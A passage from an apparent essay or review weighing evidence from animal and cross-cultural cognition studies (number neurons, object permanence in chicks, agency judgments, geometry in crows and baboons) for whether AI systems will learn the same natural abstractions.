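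The Shuar took a shorter test that left out courting and guarding. They watched two dots for 20 seconds and chose between two descriptions, so guessing would give 50% correct answers.

| Activity | 23 Shuar adults | 40 German adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 80% | 73% |
| Fighting | 71% | 83% |
| Following | 75% | 80% |
| Playing | 88% | 83% |
| All four | 79% | 80% |

The two groups also made similar mistakes, most often choosing "playing" when the dots were doing something else. The Shuar had almost no experience with computers, and Germans had made the movements, so any advantage from familiarity should have gone to the Germans. Barrett and colleagues still call their conclusion about universality tentative because they tested only two cultures.

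The test doesn't show how people reached their answers. In the original recordings, a chaser moved at an average of 740 pixels a second and a follower at 137, so speed alone would usually distinguish chasing from following. People could have attributed a goal to the faster dot, or just recognized what a chase looks like. Unlike the barrier test used with infants and chimpanzees, this test didn't measure what people expected a dot to do if its surroundings changed. It does show that Germans and Shuar connect the same patterns of movement with the same words for intentions, which is more than a preference for lifelike motion.

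The Mundurucu and Americans also recognise walking bodies from a few points of light. Pica, Jackson and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies*, tested 36 people from each group with dots that moved like the joints of a walking person, cat or pigeon. Participants judged whether the figure faced left or right. In the first of two experiments, with 18 people from each group, the Mundurucu were right on 98% of trials with upright figures and the Americans on 100%. When the figures were upside down, the scores fell to 55% and 78%.

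The researchers also scattered the dots, which hid the body's shape but kept each dot's movement the same. Both groups could still tell the direction more often than chance, probably from the movement of the feet. The Mundurucu scored lower overall, 69% against the Americans' 77%, and were much less accurate with the scattered pigeon in the second experiment. Pica and colleagues nevertheless call the ability universal. That is plausible for the upright figures, which the Mundurucu judged almost perfectly although they had never seen such animations. The result shows that people in a remote society have the sensitivity to biological motion found in newborn babies and chicks. It doesn't show whether they share a concept of agents, because recognizing which way a figure faces doesn't require recognizing a goal.

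### Does a plant count as an agent?

Groups disagree about which things can think or feel. In *Grounding principles for inferring agency*, ojalehto, Medin and García (2017) interviewed Ngöbe adults from an island community in Panama and students at an American university. In a first study, with 11 people from each group, the Ngöbe were more likely than the students to attribute capacities such as thought and hunger to plants, the sun, the rain and similar things. The researchers then interviewed 24 Ngöbe and 35 students about six capacities: memory, communication, morality, hunger, pain and fear. The table gives the average share of these capacities that people attributed to each kind of thing.

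| Kind of thing | Ngöbe adults | US students |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 99% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 70% | 39% |
| Sun, ocean and rocks | 31% | 4% |
| Computers and robots | 15% | 24% |
| Tote bag | 7% | 0% |

The two groups agreed almost completely about people and animals but differed about almost everything else. The Ngöbe were not simply more inclined to say yes, because they granted less to computers and robots than the students did.

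Many researchers would say that the Ngöbe apply a universal way of thinking about minds more widely than usual. On this view, a Ngöbe adult and an American student share one concept of an agent but disagree about whether a banana plant is one. This would resemble the marmosets that seemed to attribute goals to other marmosets but not to a box. The agreement about people and animals supports this view, as does the evidence from the Shuar. Even ojalehto and colleagues allow that people everywhere may notice the same basic cues to agency.

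But ojalehto and colleagues argue that the Ngöbe have a different concept. In their explanations, the students tended to compare other things with human minds and look for consciousness, while the Ngöbe more often talked about how a thing interacts with its surroundings and what its behaviour is directed towards. Many Ngöbe thought barking was enough to show that a dog communicates, but students often wanted to know whether the dog meant to send a message. The Ngöbe also tended to rank a thing similarly for thinking and for feeling, whatever kind of thing it was, whereas the students' two rankings matched only for humans. If the Ngöbe were just applying the American concept more widely, we would expect them to give the same kinds of reasons as the students.

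One experiment supports this argument less well than it first appears to. The researchers asked some participants whether a thing could feel hunger, and others whether it could feel hunger for something, such as food. The Ngöbe said yes for 46% of things in the first version and 60% in the second, while the wording made no reliable difference to the students. The increase among the Ngöbe was reliable for computers and even for the tote bag, but not statistically significant for plants, so the second wording may just have made it easier to say yes. The interviews also recorded what people say on reflection, which may differ from the expectations they rely on when they watch something move.

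Both readings may be true. People could share an early system that picks out agents by how they move, and their cultures could build different adult concepts on top of it. Some of the disagreement may also be about words. If a Ngöbe speaker who calls a plant hungry means that it needs rain and responds when rain comes, an American botanist would agree with everything except the word. Both can track which things respond to their surroundings and which have conscious experiences, but they differ over which distinction is the important one. In that case, there is more than one compact summary close to "agent", and a learner that found one of them would match some people's everyday concept and not others'.

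## Was the likeness inherited or reached separately?

All people inherit the same kind of brain, which may be why the Mundurucu and the French compare groups of dots in much the same way. People, chicks and fish may agree for a similar reason. All three are vertebrates, and their last common ancestor lived more than 400 million years ago. If that ancestor could already estimate number or keep track of objects, its descendants may have kept the ability. All the vertebrates in these experiments would then count as one case, but the second premise of the argument from animal minds requires several.

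The wings of bats and birds show both homology, or inherited likeness, and convergent evolution. Bats and birds inherited the same arm bones from an early land vertebrate, but that ancestor couldn't fly, so the two groups evolved wings separately. A mental ability can also be partly inherited and partly convergent. Crows and monkeys, for example, might have inherited a rough sense of how many things are in view and separately evolved the ability to remember a particular number.

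### What an independent case is worth

A standard rule of probability shows how much depends on this. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis against a rival as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | rival)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lineage without a variable for number has a 60% chance of evolving one if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and a 20% chance if the rival hypothesis is true. Each separate origin is then three times as likely under the natural abstraction hypothesis. Five separate origins would multiply the odds in its favor by 3⁵, or 243, turning odds of 1 to 10 into about 24 to 1. But if five species inherited the system from a common ancestor, it evolved only once, and the odds increase by a factor of 3, to 3 to 10. The inheritance itself is about equally likely under either hypothesis, so it adds little evidence.

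It may not be exactly equal, because evolution tends to remove what is no longer useful. But if the hypothesis made each of the five lineages 1.1 times as likely to keep the system, the factor would rise only from 3 to about 5, still far below 243.

A lineage that never evolves the variable is evidence against the hypothesis. With the same numbers, the chance of such a failure is 40% if the hypothesis is true and 80% if it is false, so each failure halves the odds. Five successes and five failures multiply the odds by only about 8. Researchers and journals are less likely to publish null results than positive ones, so a list of species that passed a test can make the evidence look stronger than the full record would.

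The factor for each separate origin also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is that learners share concepts only when they face similar pressures and limits, it too predicts repeated origins, so each factor falls towards 1.

### Number neurons in crows and monkeys

The best evidence for separate origins among vertebrates comes from single neurons. Monkeys have neurons that respond to particular numbers in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the parietal cortex, further back. Crows have similar neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a forebrain region that seems to serve much the same functions as the prefrontal cortex. The two regions are built very differently. The monkey's cortex has six layers and the crow's forebrain does not, and the two lineages have evolved separately for over 320 million years, according to *Format-dependent and format-independent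 representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity in the crow* (Ditz and Nieder, 2020).

Ditz and Nieder recorded from 376 neurons in the crows' region, without first selecting ones that responded to number. Two crows matched pictures by their number of dots, from one to four, with a one-second wait before the second picture. When the dots appeared together, 12% of the neurons responded selectively to number, and when they appeared one after another, 17% did. A typical neuron fired most for one number and less for numbers further from it. When a crow made a mistake, the neurons tuned to the number it had seen fired at about 80% of their usual rate, so their activity was related to the crow's choices.

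The curves for monkeys have the same shape, and so do those for neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, as Nieder describes. In all three species the curves get wider as the number grows, but they have about the same width on a logarithmic scale. A simple formula for such a curve is

response to n = exp( −(ln n − ln p)² / 2σ² )

where p is the number that produces the strongest response and σ sets the width. If p is 4 and σ is 0.5, the neuron fires at 38% of its maximum for both two dots and eight, because each differs from four by a factor of two. It fires at 85% for three dots and 91% for five. An animal relying on such neurons would find it slightly easier to tell four from three than from five, as monkeys and crows do.

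Crows and monkeys are also alike in having some number neurons that depend on how the dots are presented and others that do not. While the crows were looking at the dots, mostly different neurons responded to dots shown together and dots shown in sequence. Only 13 responded to number in both cases, barely more than expected by chance. During the one-second wait, another 37 neurons encoded the number regardless of how the dots had appeared. Earlier recordings from the monkey's parietal cortex also showed both kinds of neuron.

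Similar tuning curves are weaker evidence of a special relationship than they seem. Any system whose error grows in proportion to the number will tend to show wider curves for larger numbers, just as it will tend to show a ratio limit. Both species were also trained for a long time to match numbers, and some of the tuning may reflect how flexible brain tissue adapts to a practised task.

Monkeys are more closely related to people than crows are, and their precision is also closer to ours. When the dots came one at a time, the spread of the monkeys' answers was about 0.19 times the number, compared with 0.39 for crows. Nieder compares the monkeys' figure with about 0.2 for people in other experiments. Monkeys and people could have inherited a more precise version of the system, even if crows and primates first developed one separately.

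### Fish and pigeons

Young zebrafish may have neurons that respond to number before they do anything that depends on number. For *Neural Basis of Number Sense in Larval Zebrafish* (2024), Luu, Nadtochiy and colleagues held untrained larvae still in a gel and imaged their whole brains while showing them one to five dots. Even three days after fertilisation, some neurons responded to the number of dots and not to their size or spread. Most of these neurons were in the midbrain and forebrain. Each responded most strongly to a particular number, and less strongly to numbers further from it.

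That number was one for 96% of these neurons at three days and 86% at seven. Since one was also the smallest number of dots shown, a peak at one is hard to tell apart from a response that just weakens as dots are added. The peak could also come from a detector of lone small objects, which would be useful to a larva about to start hunting.

The evidence for neurons tuned to larger numbers is less secure. In seven-day-old fish, an average of about 550 out of 17,000 neurons passed the test for number. The test had a 1% threshold, so about 170 could have passed by chance. Only about 80 of the 550 responded most to two or more dots, fewer than the 170 that chance could produce. But a program trained on the activity of four seven-day-old fish was right 55% of the time when identifying which of six displays a fifth fish was seeing, compared with 17% for guessing. The program used neurons that the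 researchers had already sorted by number, which may have improved its accuracy.

Pigeon neurons respond to number differently. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, recorded from two pigeons as they matched pictures of one to five dots. The entopallium is a visual area that sends information towards the nidopallium caudolaterale. Some of its number neurons fired more as dots were added and others fired less, rather than peaking at a particular number. A compressed scale, on which the step from one to two is larger than the step from four to five, fitted both groups better than an even scale.

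The pigeons' code may be an earlier stage of the crows'. If a neuron fires only when it gets input from both a rising and a falling neuron, it will respond most to numbers in the middle, which produces a peaked curve. But rising neurons could also be measuring amount. Wu and colleagues controlled only one of density, total area and total outline in each session. They moved the electrodes before every session, so they may not have tested any single neuron against all three.

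The pigeon recordings show that neurons can carry the same quantity in more than one form. Two animals can share a variable for number even if their neurons don't look alike. The recordings don't show that two birds found different solutions to the same problem, because the researchers recorded from different parts of the brain.

### Different tissue, possibly the same origin

Zanon, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, describe the origin of number sense as an open question. They think the anatomical differences between the forebrains of birds, mammals and fish support separate origins. This is reasonable, because an ability that had stayed in one inherited structure should be found in corresponding parts of the brain in all three groups.

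But an ability can move to new brain regions during evolution. The common ancestor may have estimated number in its midbrain, and its descendants may have added forebrain regions that use the same signals. Several findings fit this idea. Zebrafish larvae have many of their number neurons in the midbrain. The pigeon's entopallium belongs to a visual pathway that runs through the optic tectum, which is also in the midbrain. Luu and colleagues also mention recent evidence that the superior colliculus, the primate counterpart of the tectum, helps process number. An old midbrain circuit could supply number signals to both the crow's nidopallium and the monkey's prefrontal cortex, and the tuned neurons in those two regions would then be newer parts of an inherited system. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the crow and monkey recordings can't rule it out.

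One null result is weak evidence against inheritance. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* reports that two crows matched numbers correctly on about 77% of trials, but neurons in their hippocampus did not respond to number. The hippocampus is one of the parts of the forebrain that birds and mammals most clearly inherited from a common ancestor. In people it lies in the medial temporal lobe, where researchers have found number neurons. If people and crows had inherited number neurons along with the hippocampus, the crows should have had them in theirs. But the human number neurons may be outside the hippocampus, and crows could have lost theirs.

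Looking at more branches of the family tree would help. If the ancestor of birds and mammals could match numbers, most of its descendants should be able to, unless they lost the ability. Nieder reports that only monkeys, apes, people and a few kinds of bird, including crows, pigeons and a parrot, have shown that they can match whichever number comes up. He takes the pattern as a sign that vertebrates differ in kind. That conclusion is premature for rodents, because they have learned to respond to one fixed number but no one has trained them on flexible matching. If rodents and reptiles did fail after serious training, the simplest explanation would be that primates and birds evolved flexible matching separately, perhaps from a rougher ability they had both inherited.

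### Does geometry follow kinship?

If people inherited an ability from early primates, baboons should be more like people in that ability than crows are. An ability that crows share with people but baboons lack would therefore suggest that it evolved separately in crows and people. For about a year, geometry seemed to be an example.

People spot a misshapen figure more easily among squares than among irregular four-sided figures. This is called the geometric regularity effect. *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants saw six quadrilaterals and picked the one with a displaced corner. The corner always moved by the same amount, but most regular shapes made the task considerably easier, including for preschoolers and for adults without formal schooling. Baboons showed no such effect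 even after extensive training. A convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition program, could predict the baboons' choices, but predicting people's choices required a "symbolic" model, which describes each shape by properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), in *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, gave a similar test to two carrion crows. The crows had already learned to peck the odd one out in sets of other pictures, but never in a set of quadrilaterals. One crow chose correctly on five of its first ten trials and the other on six, when guessing would give one or two. Over the first 60 trials they scored 48% and 57%. From early in the experiment, both did better with more regular shapes. Sablé-Meyer said in NHPR's *A crow's math skills include geometry* (2025) that he would not have expected crows to succeed, since baboons are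 much closer to people and had received much more training.

The crows' test was easier than the baboons'. Schmidbauer and colleagues moved the corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% for the baboons. The crows also had to reach 75% correct in five sessions in a row before moving on, which may have taught them to look more carefully.

The larger displacement may have made the odd shape stand out for reasons unrelated to geometry. *Response to “Crows recognize geometric regularity”* reanalysed the crows' results and found that these shapes' geometric properties can be confused with simpler visual features. It found no evidence of a regularity effect, and a convolutional network was enough to explain the crows' performance. Sablé-Meyer lists the response among his publications, as a 2026 letter in *Science Advances*, so it comes from a party to the dispute.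 Still, the objection is specific, and the same kind of model had already accounted for the baboons' results. Schmidbauer and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The claim about baboons has also been challenged. In *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) trained four macaques and four olive baboons to choose which of two shapes matched a larger sample. They then estimated how closely each group's choices followed three descriptions of the shapes. The first came from an early stage of a neural network modelled on the primate visual system, and the second came from a late stage. The third was a list of five properties: equal sides, equal angles, parallel sides, right angles and symmetry. They also applied this analysis to the 2021 results. The table gives the weight of the property list. A weight of zero would mean that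 the list added nothing to the other two descriptions.

| Group | Odd one out (2021 data) | Matching (new data) |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Preschoolers | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Himba or Tsimane' adults | 1.06 | 0.51 |

The monkeys in the first column are the baboons that had shown no regularity effect. The two results are compatible, because a baboon could rely a little on right angles or symmetry without being noticeably more accurate with squares. Li and colleagues say adults relied most on the listed properties, but this was true only in the odd-one-out task. In the matching task, adults gave these properties almost the same weight as the monkeys did.

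The list of properties may not describe what either species is doing. In the odd-one-out task, the shapes appeared at different tilts, which the network handles badly. When Li and colleagues turned the shapes upright first, the network explained the choices nearly as well as the list did. Monkeys and people may therefore share an ability to recognise a shape at any tilt, without representing right angles as such. People are probably better at it. When both were tested with tilted shapes, the list had a weight of 2.32 for preschoolers and 1.40 for monkeys. Li and colleagues emphasise a less fair comparison, in which the monkeys' weight is higher than the 0.89 for preschoolers tested with upright shapes.

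The case for separate evolution depended on crows resembling people in a way that baboons do not. The reanalysis makes crows look less like people, and Li and colleagues make baboons look more like people, so geometry is no longer much of an exception to the pattern that closer relatives are more alike. But these results don't establish inheritance either, because neural networks reproduce much of the behaviour of both animals and share no ancestors with them.

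### Brains that evolved separately

Animals without backbones offer a better chance of finding independent cases. *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2025) argues that vertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses and cuttlefish) and arthropods (such as insects and spiders) evolved complex brains and cognition independently. If all three groups represent number, and their common ancestor did not, then the ability has three separate origins. With the invented figures above, three origins would multiply the odds by 27, while adding more vertebrates would not have the same effect.

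Honeybees provide the strongest evidence from outside the vertebrates. Zanon and colleagues report that trained bees have chosen particular numbers of items, put numbers in order and performed simple arithmetic. Training lets experimenters use plain shapes and control for features such as area and density, which is difficult when animals choose between real meals.

The evidence from cuttlefish and spiders is weaker. Like many vertebrates, cuttlefish tend to choose the larger amount of food, but an animal can do this by judging volume or how easy the food is to handle. Hunting success in *Portia africana*, a spider that eats other spiders, depends on group size, which gives the spiders a reason to keep track of number but doesn't show that they do. The studies of bees, cuttlefish and spiders also concern only number, so they add no independent cases for objects or agents. A bee that can tell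 three shapes from four may have no expectations about a hidden object or about what another animal is trying to reach.

Even bees may not be a second origin of a variable for number, because they seem to use spatial frequency, the cue that zebrafish larvae turned out not to need. If bees do depend on it, they get by with a different variable while living among the same flowers and predators as many vertebrates, which would count against the third premise.

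## Do newborn animals learn these variables or hatch with them?

Whether AI systems will arrive at the variables that animals use depends partly on how the animals get them. If a chick learns within a few days that hidden objects persist, a network trained on similar data might learn it too. If the chick hatches with that expectation, it evolved over millions of years because it helped the chick's ancestors survive, and a system that learns from data might not find it.

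Nativists hold that knowledge of these variables is inborn, and empiricists hold that it comes from experience. An inborn variable would still be evidence about the world, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured an expectation that objects persist if they usually vanished. But it would give much less direct support than a learned one to the fourth premise, that AI systems will reach the same variables. One way to test these views is to raise animals in a world where such an expectation is wrong.

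### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

Wood, Ullman and colleagues built such a world for *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024). The team included Spelke and Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, which raises chicks in virtual environments. The researchers hatched chicks in darkness and wore night-vision goggles to carry them to separate chambers, where two opposite walls were computer monitors. The chambers contained no solid objects. Even the food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape.

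In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room. Nothing ever passed in front of it. During the next six days, a trial began whenever a chick walked over to the object. Two screens rose from the floor, one on each side of the object. In some trials the object moved behind one of the screens. In others, one screen slid to the middle, covered the object and slid back with the object still behind it. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded which screen the chick stood near.

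In the first minute, all eight chicks favoured the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did when the screen had moved. The preference was weak by the second minute.

The second experiment used eight new chicks, which spent their first four days watching an object go behind one of two screens. Up to 20 seconds later, the screens sank into the floor. Four chicks always saw the object where it had gone, while the other four always saw it behind the opposite screen, which it could not have reached by any continuous path. Each chick saw thousands of these events. In the tests, the screens stayed up, so chicks that had learned the swap should have waited by the opposite screen. All four chicks raised with the swap stayed nearer the screen where the object had vanished.

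The table gives the sizes of these effects as Cohen's d, the chicks' average preference divided by the standard deviation across chicks. Researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large.

| What the chicks had seen before | Test | Chicks | d, both minutes | d, first minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object never hidden | Object moves | 8 | 2.31 | 2.93 |
| Object never hidden | Screen moves | 8 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
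| Object reappears where it went | Object moves | 4 | 2.29 | 5.59 |
| Object reappears behind the other screen | Object moves | 4 | 2.00 | 2.48 |

The chicks in the second experiment completed an average of 1,661 trials each, so there is little doubt about how these birds behaved, but it is less clear how chicks in general would behave. For the four in the teleporting world, the 95% confidence interval for the average preference runs from about a fifth of the observed average to nearly twice it. If a third of all chicks could learn the swap, a sample of four would include no chicks that could about 20% of the time. If 70% could, this would happen less than 1% of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that most chicks do not learn the swap under these conditions, but a sizeable minority might.

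Wood and colleagues also describe the two groups' behaviour as nearly identical. But with only four birds in each group, an ordinary statistical test would miss a difference of 1.5 standard deviations more than half the time. Seeing thousands of violations could therefore have weakened the chicks' preference considerably without anyone noticing.

The chicks' choice is also hard to interpret. The last-place rule, going back to where the object was last seen, predicts the choice of every chick in the second experiment. The rule doesn't favor either screen when one slid over the object and back, because the object vanished midway between the screens' final positions. But the correct screen in that test was also the only one that had moved, so a chick drawn to whatever moved last would have passed. The earlier test with screens too small to hide the object is better evidence that chicks keep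 track of something out of sight, but nobody has given that test to chicks from a teleporting world.

Even on the simplest reading, the result counts against the idea that learners settle on whatever summary best fits their surroundings. In the teleporting world, the best compact summary of where a hidden object would reappear was "behind the other screen", but the chicks went to where it had vanished. Something other than the hiding events they had seen must have led them there. It could have been the visible motion they had watched, something that happened before they hatched, or an inherited tendency.

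### Visible jumps do more damage than hidden ones

Experience affects object permanence in chicks. Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, found that chicks that had never seen an object hidden developed it within a few days, but chicks whose object visibly jumped from place to place failed to develop it. Hidden jumps apparently did not change the chicks' searches.

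This pattern could mean that chicks learn object permanence from visible motion. A chick that has only seen objects move smoothly, without jumping from place to place, might expect them to move the same way when out of sight. The chicks in the teleporting world could have learned this too, because their object moved smoothly whenever they could see it. They would still have had to ignore a perfectly regular exception thousands of times, which is surprising but not impossible.

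*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how chicks raised with objects that visibly jump also fail simple tests of recognising colours and shapes. If the object moves too fast, the chicks' memory of it becomes distorted in the direction of motion. A chick that can't recognise its companion has little reason to look for it behind a screen. So the jumps could have kept the chicks from forming a stable representation of the object without affecting any expectation they had about hidden objects.

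Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Every chick that passed had watched a smoothly moving object for four days before its first test, and the scores are averages over many trials. A stricter experiment would test chicks within minutes of first seeing anything. Because imprinting takes hours, those chicks would need another reason to search.

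### What hatching with it would mean

Spelke holds that the object system is inborn and makes later learning possible. The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara, whose group ran many of the earlier chick experiments, also holds that young animals start with expectations that guide what they learn. Such an inborn bias should let an animal draw conclusions that go beyond its experience, as the chicks did when they first saw an object hidden. It should also stop the animal from learning some patterns, as apparently happened in the teleporting world.

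The best evidence for inborn expectations comes from chicks that have seen nothing before the test. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* tested 765 chicks hatched in total darkness, giving each a single choice between two displays of moving dots. Using many birds with one trial each reverses the design used in the teleporting world, and it means that learning during the test can't explain their preference for biological motion. Chicks also seem to connect their senses from the start. A chick researcher writing for Medical Xpress (2024) says that chicks' responses to what they saw depended on whether they had earlier touched smooth or bumpy objects. Scientific American's *‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language* reports that newborn chicks match sounds to rounded or spiky shapes much as people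 do.

But these results concern preferences and links between the senses, not knowledge of things out of sight. So the case for inborn knowledge is strongest for animacy cues and weaker for the variables that would matter more to the argument about AI systems.

Human babies complicate the comparison because they develop more slowly. Chicks see a partly covered object as one thing soon after hatching, but in the usual tests babies don't do so until they are about four months old. Even newborns seemed to see a single object, though, when experimenters replaced slow, gradual movement with flashes in successive positions. So rather than having to learn this ability, babies may have it from birth, with a visual system still too immature to pick up slow movement.

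*Perception of Object Persistence* (Bremner, Slater and Johnson, 2016) offers an alternative to the core knowledge account of infants. It proposes that young infants perceive that an object persists only when several visual cues together indicate it, and that infants a few months older depend less on this combination of cues. This would explain why results vary so much with the display. It also makes the expectation that objects persist look more like a perceptual skill that improves than a principle infants reason from.

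Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object more generally, in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and so leaves out how it develops in each individual. Genes affect how cells grow and connect but don't contain an expectation about objects, so the expectation has to develop somehow between the fertilised egg and the searching chick. This doesn't show that it is learned, but unless a nativist theory explains that development, we can't tell from the theory how much the outcome depends on the animal's surroundings.

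### Learning before there is anything to see

Wood's laboratory has proposed filling the gap with retinal waves, bursts of activity that spread across the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) before an animal can see. The waves need no light, and *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes them as spontaneous but not random. In mice, which are born with their eyes closed, waves cross large areas of the retina about once a minute during the first week after birth.

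A retinal wave resembles an object in some ways: it is a connected patch of activity that travels along an unbroken path, which matches the principles of cohesion and continuity. Many neurons also strengthen a connection when one cell regularly fires just before another. Together, the waves and this learning rule could teach the visual system to expect connected things that move smoothly, before the animal first sees the world. Wood and colleagues speculate that this expectation is then fixed by a critical period, a stretch of early development after which some kinds of learning slow or stop. On this account, the chicks in the teleporting world had learned object permanence, but too early for the virtual world to change it.

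This account explains continuity in what an animal sees much better than it explains object permanence. A retinal wave never passes behind anything; it simply ends. An animal that learned about objects only from waves would therefore have no obvious reason to expect a hidden companion to still be there.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, tested part of the proposal in January 2026. They trained transformers, a general-purpose type of neural network, on up to 160,000 frames of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The training had no labels and used only the order of the frames. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gives the quantity that this kind of training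 tries to reduce for each frame t:

loss(t) = −log( [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(s(t, k)/τ) )

Here s(t, k) is the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of frames t and k, the sum covers every other frame in the batch, and τ is a constant that the researchers set at 0.5. Suppose there are ten other frames. If the network describes all of them as equally similar to frame t, the loss is −log(2/10), or about 1.6. If it gives the next two frames a similarity of 1 and the other eight a similarity of 0, the loss falls to about 0.4. Training therefore pushes the network to describe frames alike when they occur within about 300 milliseconds of each other, and differently otherwise. A thing usually stays in view for longer than that while its image shifts, so the network tends to pick out features of the thing that stay the same during those shifts.

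After training on the waves, the early layers of the transformers responded to the angles of lines. The later layers grouped unfamiliar objects by shape, while untrained networks grouped them by colour. Units in later layers also responded to larger parts of the picture, as in newborn animals' visual systems. None of this happened when the researchers shuffled the order of the frames. This failure resembles that of chicks raised with jumpy objects. The formula suggests it happens because learning to describe neighbouring frames alike is useless when they have nothing in common. *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves* (Pandey, Wood and colleagues, 2026) found that sensitivity to edges also emerged with simulated waves from other species.

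These results show where edges and shapes can come from, but the January paper concludes too much from them. It argues that if adapting to retinal waves is enough to produce this organisation, genes need not play a central role. But the simulated waves follow settings measured in living chicks, whose genes helped build the retinas that produce the waves. The learning rule also assumes from the start that whatever appears a moment later is probably the same thing. This assumption gives the learner a lot of information about the kind of world it will meet, even though it isn't knowledge of objects.

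The fact that a network can learn to detect edges from retinal waves doesn't show that animals do. Mice with far fewer retinal waves have disturbed responses to edges in the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum. But according to *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, the waves do not contribute to similar responses in the retina. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* describes molecular signals and spontaneous activity working together to organise the visual cortex before sight begins. It also gives an example of how much the input matters. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eye to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part developed edge-sensitive areas like those of the visual cortex.

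If the retinal-wave account is right, the distinction between learned and inborn variables is less clear, because each chick would learn from data that its own body generated and that evolution had shaped. An AI system trained on ordinary video gets no such data before training, but ordinary video also shows many connected things moving smoothly. The account would therefore offer some hope for the fourth premise, provided that the system's learning rule uses the order of events.

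### A search that needs no model of the world

The chicks' searches may also come from a part of the brain that does not learn about objects. Animals turn towards a sudden sound or flash by reflex, and the optic tectum is central to this. This area could keep a map of the chick's surroundings that scores each place by how likely it is to contain something worth approaching. When the companion disappears, the score for the place where it was last seen would stay high for a while and then fade. The chick would walk towards the place with the highest score.

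Such a mechanism would produce the last-place rule, and the fading score would explain why the chicks lost interest during the second minute. If the scores also shift with movement in the scene, the high score would move with a sliding screen, and the chick would follow the right screen. This mechanism could have evolved because it works in a world where things do not teleport, without the chick needing to represent that fact.

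Other parts of the chick's brain might have learned that the companion reappears on the other side. The experiment can't rule this out because it measured only where the chicks stood. Experimenters could test for surprise by dropping the screens and measuring how long the chicks look. If chicks from the teleporting world look longer when the object is where they saw it go, they have learned the swap even though they don't act on it. The original result would then reflect an inflexible search habit and have no implications for how the chicks model the world.

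A simple map of scores fits other findings less well. It would need additions to explain how chicks avoid a screen too narrow to hide their companion, or how they track several objects moving between screens. There is no direct evidence that the tectum guides these searches. Still, the explanation is a good reason not to treat the teleporting-object experiment as proof that chicks have a concept of an enduring object. If it is correct, the behaviour is a poor guide to what a learner such as an AI system extracts from data, because the chicks did not learn it.

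### Raising networks in copies of the chicks' chambers

Researchers can test how much general learning can achieve by training a network on the visual experience a chick would have. Wood's laboratory does this with digital twins, which are virtual copies of the chicks' chambers built in a video game engine. A simulated camera moves around the virtual chamber and records what a chick could have seen, and the network learns from those images alone.

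Most of this work concerns recognising an object from new angles. In the original experiment, 35 chicks each spent a week with one object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. They then chose between that object, shown from 12 ranges of viewpoints (11 of them new), and an unfamiliar one. Most recognised their own object, even when the unfamiliar one looked more like the view they had grown up with. At the time, Justin Wood took this as a sign that newborn brains come with powerful machinery for recognising objects.

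The twin studies changed his mind. In the 2024 comparison by Pandey and colleagues, five kinds of self-taught convolutional network scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on the same task after seeing 10,000 pictures from the virtual chamber. The wiring of these networks is built on the assumption that nearby points in a picture belong together. Part of their success came from this wiring, because untrained networks scored 60.1% with ten layers and 76.1% with 34. Transformers, which lack the assumption, gained much more from training and also reached the chicks' level. The networks that learned from the order of the pictures tended to do well or badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a general ability to learn from sequences is enough to explain the chicks' performance, without inborn features specific to objects.

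The researchers scored the networks by training a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoints. The chicks had no such labels. The networks still did better than chance when the labels came from only one range. In a fairer test, the researchers used no labels and measured each network's error in reconstructing pictures of the two objects. Most of the networks made larger errors with the unfamiliar object, but the published statistics imply a difference of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the largest transformer showed no reliable difference. So these networks contain the information needed for recognition, but matching the chicks without labels is harder.

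Networks that have to act have done worse. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 artificial agents into copies of the same chambers, where they could turn and move. The agents learned from a built-in reward for novelty.

| | Chicks | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent near the familiar object instead of a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
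| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

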